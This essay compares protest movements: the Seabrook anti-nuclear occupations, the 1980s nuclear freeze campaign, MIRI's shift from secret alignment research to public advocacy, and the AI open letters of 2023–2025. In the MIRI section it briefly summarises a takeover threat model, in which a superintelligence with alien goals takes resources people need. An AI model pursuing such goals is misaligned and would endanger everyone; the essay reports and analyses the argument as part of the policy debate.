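This dispute grew out of an older one about whether to cross the fence around the construction site. The occupiers had stayed outside it in 1977, so they had not physically stopped any construction. A group that became known as the "action faction" wanted to go through the fence and resist removal nonviolently. These members had lost faith in civil disobedience, in which protesters break the law openly and accept arrest. They thought it had worked in 1977 only because the authorities let people onto the site and then set high bail, and they didn't expect the state to repeat those mistakes.

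Both sides appealed to the phrase "life before property". Leerer explains that some supporters of fence cutting thought it put life first because it allowed people to stop a dangerous plant. Others thought that destroying property was a necessary challenge to the greater destruction caused by nuclear power. Some opponents regarded property damage as violence. Others, including Leerer, objected mainly that it would damage public trust in the alliance. Evidence about public opinion might have changed the minds of this last group, but it could not settle whether cutting a fence is violent.

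In January 1979 a congress considered 55 proposals and passed none. About 150 members met again in March, in Worcester, Massachusetts, to repair the alliance. Many wanted to allow an 80% vote when discussion was hopelessly deadlocked, but one member pointed out that this could mean overruling 30 people in the room. They settled on 90%. The old rule still applied, so they had to adopt the new one by consensus, and five people objected. The woman running the meeting asked each of them whether they would let it pass with the objection noted. All five agreed, and the room cheered.

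The new rule failed to settle the first major dispute. In June a task force proposed an occupation in which protesters would cut the fences and wear helmets and gas masks. Critics answered that cutting fences was violent and that the equipment would provoke the police. Neither side had enough votes to win, so the alliance agreed to endorse the occupation if the task force ran it as a separate organisation. The militants therefore founded the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook, which required only a 75% majority. The split was fairly amicable and narrower than the later break between PauseAI and Stop AI, since both Seabrook groups were willing to break the law.

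The new coalition said its members would cut their way in and then do no further damage, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Seabrook Protesters Prepare at Site* (1979). On 6 October 1979 between 2,500 and 3,000 people tried to get in, and police drove them off with tear gas, clubs and water cannons. The television pictures won over some critics. McKibben (1979), in *Seabrook Protest*, reported that several members of a group formed to oppose the occupiers' tactics watched the evening news and then carried their sleeping bags to the occupiers' camp. In January 1980 the Clamshell Alliance agreed to support any protest that avoided "violence against people" (The Harvard Crimson, *Clamshell Coalition Agrees on Tactics*), a condition that did not rule out cutting fences.

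The coalition tried again in May 1980. About 1,500 people came on the first day and fewer each day after, and the police easily kept them out. Stopping them cost the state and the utility as much as $750,000, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Seabrook anti-nuclear protest*. NH Radical History judges that the coalition's aggressive tactics made the state look better than the demonstrators. Protesters McKibben interviewed in 1979 believed the opposite, and neither account cites a poll.

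Both organisations shrank. A Clamshell rally in June 1979 attracted only several hundred people and left the alliance in debt. Downey writes that both groups had disbanded by the end of 1981. According to NH Radical History, the alliance dissolved gradually after 1988, following another round of mass protests, so the name evidently remained in use after the organisation Downey had studied disbanded.

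### Explanations for the split

Kauffman blames consensus for much of the trouble in groups like the Clamshell Alliance. She argues that it favours people with unlimited time and lets cranks, or even police agents, hold up everyone else. Summerhays, in *Trading one superstition for another*, replies that she never asks whether groups that vote have the same problems. In the Alliance, consensus explains the crisis of 1978 better than the split of 1979. The Alliance took two months to reach a decision, so it could not easily respond to an offer with a deadline. But by the time the members split, they needed only 90% agreement. A simple majority would have given them a decision about the fences, and the losing side could still have left. The breakaway coalition needed only 75% agreement, and it didn't last either.

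Many members dated the decline from the committee's breach of trust. Leerer thinks existing divisions would have destroyed the alliance anyway, although she helped push the decision through and has an interest in thinking so. A complaint from August 1977 supports her view, because it shows that the committee's authority was in dispute long before Rath made his offer. In Fifth Estate's *Did Pacifists Block Militant Action?*, a militant describes leaving the alliance because the coordinating committee had overruled a vote to admit people without nonviolence training.

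The alliance had also neglected the residents it depended on. If Clancy remembers the 1977 congress correctly, members knew a year in advance that local support for an occupation was weak. She was writing some three decades later, knowing how things had turned out, but Leerer, who disagreed with the militants and lived near the plant, also says the alliance had failed to prepare its neighbours for the state's warnings.

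In a 1979 article, which Downey summarises, the sociologist Steven Barkan argued that the alliance had too few protesters to seriously disrupt a nuclear plant, so it needed public sympathy. But he argued that the choices that won sympathy, such as holding a legal rally, damaged solidarity inside the group.

Downey thought Barkan had cause and effect the wrong way round. In his view, the alliance posed little threat because its members' ideology had led them to rule out more disruptive tactics. They believed that industry and government used nuclear power to dominate ordinary people. They wanted to defeat this system through an organisation in which nobody dominated anybody. As the alliance grew, these goals conflicted because consensus treated everyone as equals but prevented quick action.

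Downey imagines 20,000 people at Seabrook prepared to use bombs, to show that more disruption was possible. The example is weak because the rally drew so many people partly by being peaceful and legal. His theory does explain why members spent an exhausting weekend moving from unanimity to 90% agreement, which would make little sense if they had cared only about efficiency. However, the theory is hard to test, and Downey asks only that such an account be plausible. The two explanations are also compatible, since Barkan identifies the pressure on the alliance and Downey explains why its members found so few acceptable responses.

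Barbara Epstein's *Political Protest and Cultural Revolution* (1991) places the alliance at the start of a wider direct action movement that wanted to rebuild society on equality and nonviolence. That ambition helps explain the bitterness of the arguments over procedure. A former member told Downey that making the process succeed was "sort of a goal". People who felt this way could regard a well-run meeting as an achievement, while the action faction cared whether construction had stopped.

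The timing fits Balser's view that outside events turn disputes into splits. The state's offer brought the disagreement into the open, and the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979 encouraged the militants to call for another occupation. The evidence is weaker for Gerlach's hope that a split helps a movement grow, since attendance fell at both groups' protests, though the coalition's failures at the fence may have reduced its attendance as much as the split did.

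### What the protests did to the plant

Seabrook's owners cancelled one of the two reactors, and the other began operating in 1990. The utility went bankrupt. The protesters may not deserve much credit for the cancellation, because the project had severe financial problems of its own. By May 1980 its estimated cost had risen from $1 billion to $3.1 billion, and high interest rates had forced the company to lay off 2,500 construction workers. The Christian Science Monitor found that supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that finance was the biggest factor.

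Some of that financial pressure was political. Hugh Gallen replaced Thomson as governor after campaigning against the utility's plan to pay for the plant with higher electricity rates, and he signed a law that stopped the utility from charging customers for unfinished construction. Clamshell members had also campaigned on rates, which was less famous than the occupations but may have done the project more harm.

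Historians credit the protests more for their effect on the country than for their effect on Seabrook. Tom Wellock, historian at the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, said in the Boston Globe's *Legacy of Seabrook nuclear protest debated* (2017) that the alliance made nuclear power a national issue, inspired similar groups and influenced policymakers. Political leaders had once promised as many as 1,000 American reactors by the end of the twentieth century, but the country built far fewer.

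*The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power* (2001) argues that changes in financial and energy markets threatened nuclear power in the early 1970s, and that the political effort to defend the industry provoked the protests. Piazza and Perretti (2019) found that protest increased after a company cancelled a reactor, apparently because success encouraged activists. A correlation between protests and cancellations is therefore poor evidence that the protests came first. Protesters most likely sped up a decline that had begun without them.

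Some of them have since had to weigh that result against climate change. Robin Thompson, who spent 11 days in an armory in 1977, told the Boston Globe that rising carbon emissions gave her pause, but she still thought nuclear power was a disaster waiting to happen.

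## The nuclear freeze campaign: one short demand and many organisations

In December 1979, two months after police drove protesters back from the fence at Seabrook, the defence researcher Randall Forsberg spoke at the annual meeting of Mobilization for Survival, an American group that opposed nuclear weapons and nuclear power. The organisations behind the group wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both countries to stop.

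The speech led to the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, the largest American peace movement of the 1980s. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* recounts that Forsberg first wanted peace groups to unite behind both a nuclear freeze and an end to military intervention abroad, but dropped the second aim before she spoke. She then drafted a "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", circulated it among leading activists for comment, and published it in April 1980 with three religious and pacifist organisations.

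### What the Call asked for

The Call was four pages long, but its demand fitted into one sentence. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* quotes its demand that the two superpowers adopt a "mutual freeze on the testing, production, and deployment of nuclear weapons". The freeze would also cover missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry these weapons, but neither country would have to give up a weapon it already had. Forsberg argued that each side could check on the other with the monitoring methods it already used, and that this would be easier than under the existing arms treaties, presumably because any new missile would be a violation.

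The demand specified exactly what would stop but left much else open. The freeze was meant as a first step towards reductions, but the demand did not specify how deep these should go or whether they had to end in abolition. It also did not address conventional forces or who was to blame for the arms race. The timing was slightly unsettled too, since the freeze is "immediate" in the version that Santese (2023) quotes in *The SDI* but not in the one Maar quotes.

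These gaps made the freeze easier to sign. Pacifists could support it as the beginning of disarmament, while arms control experts could support it because it preserved the balance between the superpowers. Churches that had never taken a position on missile numbers could endorse it on moral grounds. Maar later called the idea "at once both conservative and radical" (quoted in Cortright, 2022, *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*). It was conservative because it asked neither side to disarm alone, and radical because it would have stopped the making of new weapons altogether.

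The freeze demand was also easy to explain. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) reduces it to "We stop where we are -- together." The one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 is about as simple, while the Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026 has 34 principles.

Some radicals disliked what the demand left out. FoundSF's *Smile and say "Freeze"* complained that Senator Edward Kennedy, the freeze's best-known supporter in Congress, expected it to require a large build-up of conventional arms. It argued that the Pentagon might well accept this because it would get wars it could actually fight. Forsberg's original second aim would have ruled out this reading, but would probably have put off many of the people who signed.

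The campaign asked the same of both countries, which gave it some protection against the charge that it served Moscow. President Ronald Reagan still said in November 1982 that foreign agents had helped instigate it, citing two *Reader's Digest* articles and a congressional report. The chairman of the committee that produced the report replied that, according to the FBI and CIA, there was no evidence that the Soviet Union directed the campaign. The FBI's own report, released in declassified form the following March, reached the same conclusion.

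### From town meetings to Central Park

Forsberg and a colleague, George Sommaripa, planned to build support in stages between 1980 and 1984, starting with peace organisations, then major interest groups, then the general public, and entering electoral politics last. But local enthusiasts in western Massachusetts put the freeze on the ballot in November 1980. This dismayed the movement's leaders, who feared losing the first test. The freeze won 59% of the vote and carried 30 of the 33 communities there that chose Reagan for president on the same day.

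Activists founded the national campaign at a conference at Georgetown University in March 1981. It was a loose coordinating body with few staff, and its members deliberately put the headquarters in St. Louis, far from the established peace groups on the East Coast. Randy Kehler became its coordinator. He had organised the Massachusetts vote and had once gone to prison for resisting the draft.

Support then grew very quickly:

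- In March 1982, 159 of the 180 Vermont town meetings that considered a freeze voted for it.
- On 12 June 1982 a huge crowd marched to Central Park in New York. Wittner puts it at nearly a million, while a news agency's photo caption gives 750,000. By either count it was the largest political demonstration the country had seen.
- That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties. It lost in only one state, Arizona, and in three of the localities. The campaign counted 11.6 million votes in favour and 7.9 million against.
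- Five polls in 1983 found average support of 72%, with 20% opposed.

By November 1983 more than 370 city councils had endorsed the freeze, along with one or both houses of 23 state legislatures. Some supporters avoided associating themselves with the campaign. The Catholic bishops' 1983 pastoral letter called for agreements to halt testing, production and deployment, in words that matched the Call's, but did not explicitly endorse the freeze proposal. The bishops also condemned abortion in the letter and asked peace activists who disagreed to reconsider. A coalition with a single demand could accommodate this because nobody had to accept the rest of the letter.

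### Quarrels inside the movement

Running a campaign together was harder. In California the businessman Harold Willens paid for much of the campaign for a statewide freeze referendum, made decisions in Los Angeles and expected activists elsewhere to follow them. He worried that a "stupid, silly fringe group" would otherwise take over. The campaign spent about $2 million on advertising, including ads with the actors Paul Newman and Jack Lemmon. Local organisers complained that it had neglected the volunteer networks that could produce a hundred letters to a congressman at short notice. The measure passed by 52% to 48%, well below the average support for freeze measures elsewhere, though Reagan had been the state's governor and his administration campaigned hard against it.

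The sociologist Robert Benford studied arguments of this kind in a 1993 article on "frame disputes", meaning disputes over how a movement should define and present its cause. He worked mainly with groups in Austin, Texas, and divided the disputes into three types. Another of his 1993 articles on the same movement, *You Could Be the 100th Monkey*, draws on a four-year field study.

| Type of dispute | What people argue about | An example from the freeze years |
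|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | What the problem is and who or what causes it | Whether to campaign against the weapons or the deeper causes of the arms race |
| Prognostic | What should be done | Whether to ask for a unilateral or a mutual halt |
| Resonance | How to present the cause so that people respond | Whether celebrity advertisements help or hurt |

The Call had settled the main dispute about what to do by choosing a mutual halt. It avoided the dispute about what the problem was, so local groups had to deal with that themselves whenever they wrote a leaflet or planned an event.

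Benford found that disputes affected groups differently. They used up time and energy and contributed to the decline of some organisations, but they could also bring members of the same faction closer together and encourage groups to divide up the work. This supports Ghaziani and Kretschmer's point that infighting can be useful, although a close study of one city can't show how often it is. The study also provides little evidence about the national campaign, where most of the trouble came from allies outside the movement.

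### What Congress did to the demand

Kennedy and his Republican colleague Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution in the Senate in March 1982, about two years earlier than the campaign had planned. The Call had asked the two governments to stop, but the resolution asked them to "decide when and how to achieve a mutual and verifiable freeze". A president could have complied by deciding to freeze in ten years' time.

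The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202 in August 1982 and passed another by 278 to 149 in May 1983. Between the two votes, members added so many qualifications that the text grew from 16 lines to 152, according to *Peace Movements and Policy* (Cortright, 2024). Leon Panetta, a Democratic congressman, told both hawks and doves that "you can interpret anything you want in this resolution". The resolution was not binding. A week after it passed, Congress authorised money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads, and in the autumn the Senate rejected the freeze.

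A vague document may attract broad support, only for politicians to empty it of meaning. Meyer makes a similar argument in *How to Save the World*. He writes that movements recruit around demands that fit on a placard but often falter when they have to fill in the details, because organisers and officials can use the same words and mean different things. He adds that a citizens' movement is badly suited to supervising the negotiation of an arms treaty.

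The freeze supports the second half of the argument better than the first. The Call was more specific than most protest demands because it specified which activities would stop and in which countries. The senators who took it up added the loophole about "when and how". The campaign had not meant the Call as a draft law and was unprepared for a fight over legislative wording. ControlAI has tried to avoid this problem by writing its own bill, though Parliament could still amend it.

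A tougher text might not have saved the campaign either. Meyer (1993), in *Institutionalizing Dissent*, argues that the American system weakens dissident movements by including them. Power is divided among so many offices that challengers can easily find somewhere to take part, and doing so fragments and co-opts them. On this view, Congress would also have absorbed a precise demand, but more slowly.

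Many of the groups in the freeze campaign also lobbied Congress to refuse money for one weapon, the MX missile, and over several years they helped cut the planned force from 200 missiles to 50. This demand was specific enough that a legislator who voted for the missile could hardly claim to have opposed it. But the MX was an unusually easy target, because the original plan to move the missiles around 25,000 square miles of Utah and Nevada united ranchers, environmentalists, Native American communities and the Mormon church against it. The MX campaign also benefited from the broader freeze movement. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credit the freeze movement with Congress's decision in December 1982 to hold up production money for the MX, which they describe as the first defeat of its kind for a modern president. The freeze's vague demand may therefore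 have helped by creating pressure that lobbyists could use to pursue a more specific one.

### Decline and merger

The White House had meanwhile decided to borrow the campaign's language. In 1982 James Cicconi, an aide to Reagan's chief of staff, advised that the administration would not co-opt much of the movement unless it adopted the word "freeze". Reagan never adopted the word, but in March 1983, while the House was debating the resolution, he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a missile shield, and said it could make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Activists found it hard to organise against a research project whose stated goal was so close to their own. Santese notes that Gallup last asked about the freeze in September 1984, after which pollsters asked about the shield.

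In April 1982 the Federation of American Scientists thought voters might come to punish any legislator who opposed the freeze. The 1984 election gave little support to that theory. All the major Democratic candidates for president endorsed the freeze, the party put it in its platform, and a new political committee, Freeze Voter, mobilised thousands of volunteers, but Reagan won 49 states. Many people who supported the freeze evidently voted for him, perhaps because he now sounded as worried about nuclear war as they were.

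Maar writes in a later book that the defeat did the campaign "irreparable damage". Cortright, a scholar who took part in the movement, thinks this is overstated. The campaign faltered, but membership of other disarmament groups kept rising until about 1986. Activists turned to the narrower goal of cutting off money for nuclear tests, which Congress eventually did. But press coverage had fallen sharply after 1983, and in 1987 the campaign merged with an older group, the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE). The combined organisation called itself SANE/Freeze and became Peace Action in the 1990s.

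The campaign therefore faded without a schism like the one at Seabrook, roughly as Zald and Ash's theory predicts for an organisation that asked so little of its members. Its decline also fits the prediction that a coalition built around one threat weakens when the threat seems to recede. Meyer describes this as a paradox in which officials who respond to a movement make it harder for the movement to keep people active.

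### Whether the campaign changed Reagan's policy

Wittner makes the strongest claim for the campaign, arguing that it had achieved its objectives by the early 1990s. He points out that Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement his predecessors negotiated. In April 1982, weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn 1983, he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons.

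There is good evidence that the White House was worried. David Gergen, its communications director, recalled a widespread view that the freeze was "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". Robert McFarlane, who became national security adviser, told Wittner in 1999 that he had seen it as a threat to both Reagan's re-election and his weapons programme. This testimony is more believable because officials rarely like to admit that protesters influenced them. Santese adds that public pressure led Reagan in May 1982 to propose cuts in long-range weapons, before he had finished the military build-up he thought should come first.

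But an administration can change its rhetoric to avoid changing its policy. Reagan's "zero option" of 1981 offered to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. According to the History News Network, a State Department official told a European activist that the idea came from her movement's banners. The administration expected Moscow to refuse, and Moscow did. Negotiations remained largely deadlocked until Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, by which time the freeze campaign was past its peak.

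Some historians give more weight to Reagan himself, who they say had long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Maar replies that they overlook domestic politics, and that Reagan mostly left the details of nuclear policy to advisers who detested arms control. Both views may be partly right, because a president who privately hated nuclear weapons would have found it easier to act on that feeling once 70% of voters shared it.

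Gorbachev's part is hard to separate from the movement's. He often met Western peace activists and said that his thinking had absorbed their demands, so Wittner counts his concessions as a success for them too. That may be generous, since Gorbachev also had his own reasons to cut military spending and had nothing to lose by praising Western protesters. The freeze itself never happened, but the agreements that followed went further in some respects because they required the destruction of existing weapons. The first, in 1987, removed the missiles in Europe on the terms of the zero option. Cortright remembers discussing that treaty with members of the German Green Party, who were surprisingly glum about it. They had failed to keep the missiles out in 1983 and were not sure whether the treaty counted as a victory for them.

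## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: from secret research to public campaigning

In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced that it would keep most of its new research secret, even from other people working on AI safety. In 2024 it made public campaigning its top priority, and the following year its two best-known figures published a book calling for a worldwide halt to the race for superintelligence.

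### Why MIRI stopped publishing

MIRI worked on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Its *2018 Update*, published under the name of its executive director, Nate Soares, explained that researchers were still too confused about the problem to solve it directly. They could not say precisely what it meant for a machine to "optimise" something or to aim at a goal. Soares compared this confusion to that of mathematicians in 1700, when even the best of them talked nonsense about infinity. Students can now learn to handle infinity because later mathematicians worked out the concepts.

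Some staff had begun to test new ideas by writing software. One aim was to replace gradient descent, the process of repeated small corrections that trains nearly all modern AI, with a method whose results people could understand and steer from the start. Soares said MIRI would not share the technical details any time soon. Its research was now "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning the institute kept results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular benefit for safety.

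Soares used two pieces of mathematics to explain the information hazard. In interval arithmetic, a computer keeps an upper and a lower bound for each number instead of one approximate value. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so its inventor could publish it without helping anyone build more powerful AI. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but the people who developed machine learning relied on it. Soares thought MIRI should spread its discoveries as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, but that publishing them might help someone build a dangerous system sooner if they were like probability theory. He also thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind a discovery was, because people can take years to find out where an idea leads, so he favoured long delays before publishing.

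Soares conceded that this argument would matter less if existing methods were already close to human-level AI, since developers would then reach it without MIRI's ideas. His colleagues disagreed about how likely that was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if existing methods were that close. The leading companies have since made enormous progress with descendants of the methods they were using in 2018, so MIRI's secrecy probably prevented little harm, though nobody could have been sure of that at the time.

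Besides information hazards, Soares had two other reasons for secrecy. He thought that writing papers took time away from research, and that MIRI's early results were of little use to anyone else. He compared those results to the notebooks of Michael Faraday. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed their hundreds of pages on electricity and magnetism into a few equations, and most scientists could wait for those. The claim that the results were of little use is hard to reconcile with the worry about information hazards, because an idea too rough to help a safety researcher seems unlikely to help an AI company. Both can be right only if the danger was that somebody might build on a rough idea years later.

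The remaining argument was that secrecy helped researchers think. MIRI's researchers said they shied away from promising thoughts because they would first have to work out whether these were safe to share. They reported that they could think more freely when the institute set up "closed" rooms and retreats. The new rule let them explore an idea with colleagues and assess its dangers only before it left the institute. But these reports came from people who had mostly chosen the policy themselves, and feeling freer does not necessarily lead to more discoveries.

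### How the rule worked

Everyone in a closed room understood that their conversation would stay there, "except perhaps after some lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with everyone's active support. MIRI could then release a finding to the general public, only to other secretive safety groups, or only to groups it trusted to take security seriously. Soares did not say who would make these decisions or what would count as a large enough benefit.

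The rule also changed how MIRI judged its own work. Scientists normally learn whether a result is good from reviewers' criticism and from whether other researchers use it. MIRI gave up most of this feedback. Its staff instead asked whether a result had made them less confused, and Soares acknowledged that they had to judge this mostly by abstract argument, with little support from working demonstrations. He offered recruits some firmer tests, such as whether a program passed its automatic checks or whether they had a proof. These tests can catch mistakes, but they can't show that the work will help make AI safe, which most outsiders doubted.

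Soares said openly that he expected secrecy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers and judge which ones were good. He also expected MIRI to get less feedback from scholars elsewhere and to have more trouble collaborating with the few outsiders who cared about the same problems. Donors would not be able to see what they were paying for. To find staff, MIRI held workshops and summer programmes and advised applicants to approach anyone they already knew there, much as Erickson would have predicted of a secretive organisation.

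Within weeks, a pseudonymous writer called Larks, who had donated to MIRI for years, declined to do so that December because it disclosed too little. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review*, Larks's comparison of charities, described MIRI as the largest group devoted purely to existential risk from AI. LessWrong's users were more receptive. The highest-rated comment under Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), the forum's link to the announcement, was about the value of focus.

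### The research disappoints

In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research push it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Neither Soares nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as the main line of work. Outsiders could not check this verdict or the earlier optimism, but a charity that depends on donations has little reason to exaggerate its failures.

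It is hard to say whether secrecy was to blame. Secrecy may make mistakes last longer, but MIRI took about three years to notice that its approach was not working, which is not obviously slow for basic research. The problem was also hard enough that an open project might have failed too, and research groups that published freely have not solved alignment either. Still, other researchers can learn from a published failure which approaches to avoid, and MIRI kept most of this work private.

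### What former members said about secrecy

In October 2021 two former insiders published accounts of how secrecy had affected people. The first was about another organisation, Leverage Research, a Bay Area group that studied psychology and hoped to develop people capable of improving the world on a large scale. Zoe Curzi, a former member, wrote in *My Experience with Leverage Research* that members spent hours in sessions where colleagues with power over them probed their thoughts and motives. By her account, the group discouraged members from discussing its work with outsiders, and when it broke up in 2019 it asked them to accept limits on what they would disclose. She described lasting psychological harm and a fear of retaliation. Two months later another former member, who writes as Cathleen, gave a much more favourable account in *In Defense of Attempting Hard Things* and argued that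 outsiders had misunderstood the group.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher who left MIRI in 2017, responded to Curzi within days with a post about her own experience with MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that taught reasoning skills at workshops. The two organizations were close, and CFAR's president, Anna Salamon, sat on MIRI's board. Taylor recalled that MIRI had told its researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because a colleague with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. She also said Soares had told her that the pieces needed to build human-level AI were probably already public, but would not explain how they fitted together. Taylor had a psychotic episode a few months after she left. She believed that secrecy and constant talk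 of catastrophe had contributed to it, and compared the atmosphere to the one Curzi had described.

Several people disputed the comparison or the facts. A friend of Curzi's objected that Taylor had borrowed the structure of Curzi's account and so implied that the two organisations had done similar things. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and popular blogger in the community, thought a separate social circle, and drug use within it, had more to do with the breakdowns than MIRI or CFAR did. He later added that the man he had placed at the centre of that circle disagreed, and that they were still trying to establish the details. An anonymous commenter made harsher allegations about CFAR, and Duncan Sabien, who used to work there, contradicted many of them.

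All of this is testimony, mostly about private conversations several years earlier. Taylor's description of the rules is fairly believable because it resembles what MIRI published in 2018, although she had left by then. It also suggests a drawback Soares did not mention, that people inside a closed group may have talked more freely but known less about what their other colleagues were doing. Her explanation of her illness is much harder to assess, because a handful of breakdowns in one social network, with no comparison group, is too little evidence to separate the effects of secrecy from those of drugs, isolation, prior vulnerability or a sincere belief that the world might end.

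A far smaller group had already broken with the same community. Outsiders call its members "Zizians" after Ziz LaSota, a blogger whom police arrested with three others in 2019 at a protest outside a CFAR retreat. The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* links the group to six deaths since 2022, including two of its own members. It reported that seven people were in jail in three states early in 2026 and that none had yet stood trial. Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, in Vermont in January 2025, and could face the death penalty. Her lawyers dispute the official account of the traffic stop that led to the shooting, according to NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026). In September 2026 the judge complained that the two sides were exchanging evidence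 too slowly and set another hearing for 23 November (Keays, 2026, *'If you can't do it, I'll do it'*). Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko in June with killing her parents, according to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026). The district attorney acknowledged that there was no "smoking gun" (Barmann, 2026, *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged*). LaSota will represent herself against a federal gun charge in Maryland (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*). She has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged her with any of the killings (Moise, 2026, *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*). The group does not represent the thousands of people who have read LessWrong or attended a CFAR workshop.

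### The turn to the public

In the 2018 announcement, Salamon had approvingly described MIRI as "sitting reclusively off by itself" and leaving politics and outreach mostly to others. Soares had written that the institute's advantage did not lie in outreach. MIRI reversed this position in January 2024. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the first since July 2022, explained to supporters that the new top priority was "broad public communication and policy change". Staff had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, but somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to stop the most advanced AI development for a very long time. Malo Bourgon, who had run operations, became chief executive, and Soares became president.

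By the end of the year, MIRI (2024) had concluded that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It thought an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend work on the most advanced systems. This judgement covered the whole field as well as MIRI's own projects. It also weakened the old case for secrecy, because MIRI now wanted to spread an argument about the danger, which had to reach as many people as possible to be useful.

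MIRI needed different people for campaigning, and it set up new teams. One reader of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* praised the decision to campaign but wondered whether staff recruited for technical knowledge and optimism about alignment could do it. A member of MIRI's communications staff, answering a question from the Effective Altruism Forum user Roko, wrote that the institute now had a communications team and a technical governance group, and did much less alignment research than before. The communications team divided its output into "rock content", meant to last, and "wave content", which responds to the news, and was putting more effort into rock content. MIRI also did some work in Washington, but its status as a 501(c)(3) charity limits how much it can lobby, a restriction that ControlAI's American arm does not face.

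The most prominent result of the new strategy was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. They argue that because developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, they can't choose precisely what the systems will want. A superintelligence with even slightly alien goals would, in their view, have reasons to take resources that people need to live. They therefore want an international agreement that bans such systems and monitors the computer chips needed to train them.

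The book became a New York Times bestseller. It also reflects a different theory of how ideas spread from the one Soares held in 2018. He believed then that a small group could clarify its concepts in private and that other researchers would later adopt them, as he thought had happened with Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. By 2025 he and Yudkowsky were writing for people who would never do alignment research but could vote or put pressure on those in government.

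The book appears to have changed at least one legislator's mind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a sympathetic source who shares many of the authors' fears, writes that it directly persuaded Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, to take the risk of extinction seriously. In September 2026 Casar joined Sanders in introducing the American bill against superintelligence, as Common Dreams reported in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026). ControlAI had also advised on the bill, so the book was not the only influence on it.

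Soares, who would sign a statement against Anthropic that November, told Matt Stieb of Intelligencer that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he describes arranging to meet one representative in Washington and having about six stop by to ask questions such as how much time was left. Soares thought it was the first time they had asked. The book had been out for about a year by then, but Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic. Lawmakers were also alarmed by a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A legal group has sued OpenAI over the hack. These events probably did more than the book to bring lawmakers to the meeting, though the book had made Soares someone they knew to ask.

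## The open letters of 2023 and 2025, and the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics

In October 2025, a month after his book with Yudkowsky came out, Nate Soares signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Mowshowitz recounts in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Soares would have worded it differently but did not want to hold out over small differences. The statement was the third widely publicised text of its kind in less than three years. The first, an open letter of March 2023, had drawn public attention to a quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics researchers, though both groups wanted to restrain the AI companies.

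### Three documents and their signers

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually called the pause letter, asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose one if the labs did not act quickly. It also asked for outside audits, new regulators, watermarks on synthetic media and legal liability for harm that AI causes.

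The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence ranks "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war and calls reducing it "a global priority". The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 is nearly as short. It calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed "safely and controllably".

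| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2023 | May 2023 | October 2025 |
| Length | About 590 words | 22 words | 30 words |
| Demand | Six-month halt to training above a named level, plus new regulation | Higher priority for the risk, with no particular action | Ban until two conditions hold |
| Prominent signers | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Russell | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Wozniak, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice |
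| Immediate effect | No pause, but a worldwide argument | Company heads on record about extinction | No ban, but joint opposition from left and right |

The extinction statement was the easiest for an AI company to accept, because Altman, Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic could sign it and keep training models. Neither Altman nor the chief executives of Microsoft and Google had signed the pause letter, according to Communications of the ACM. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement.

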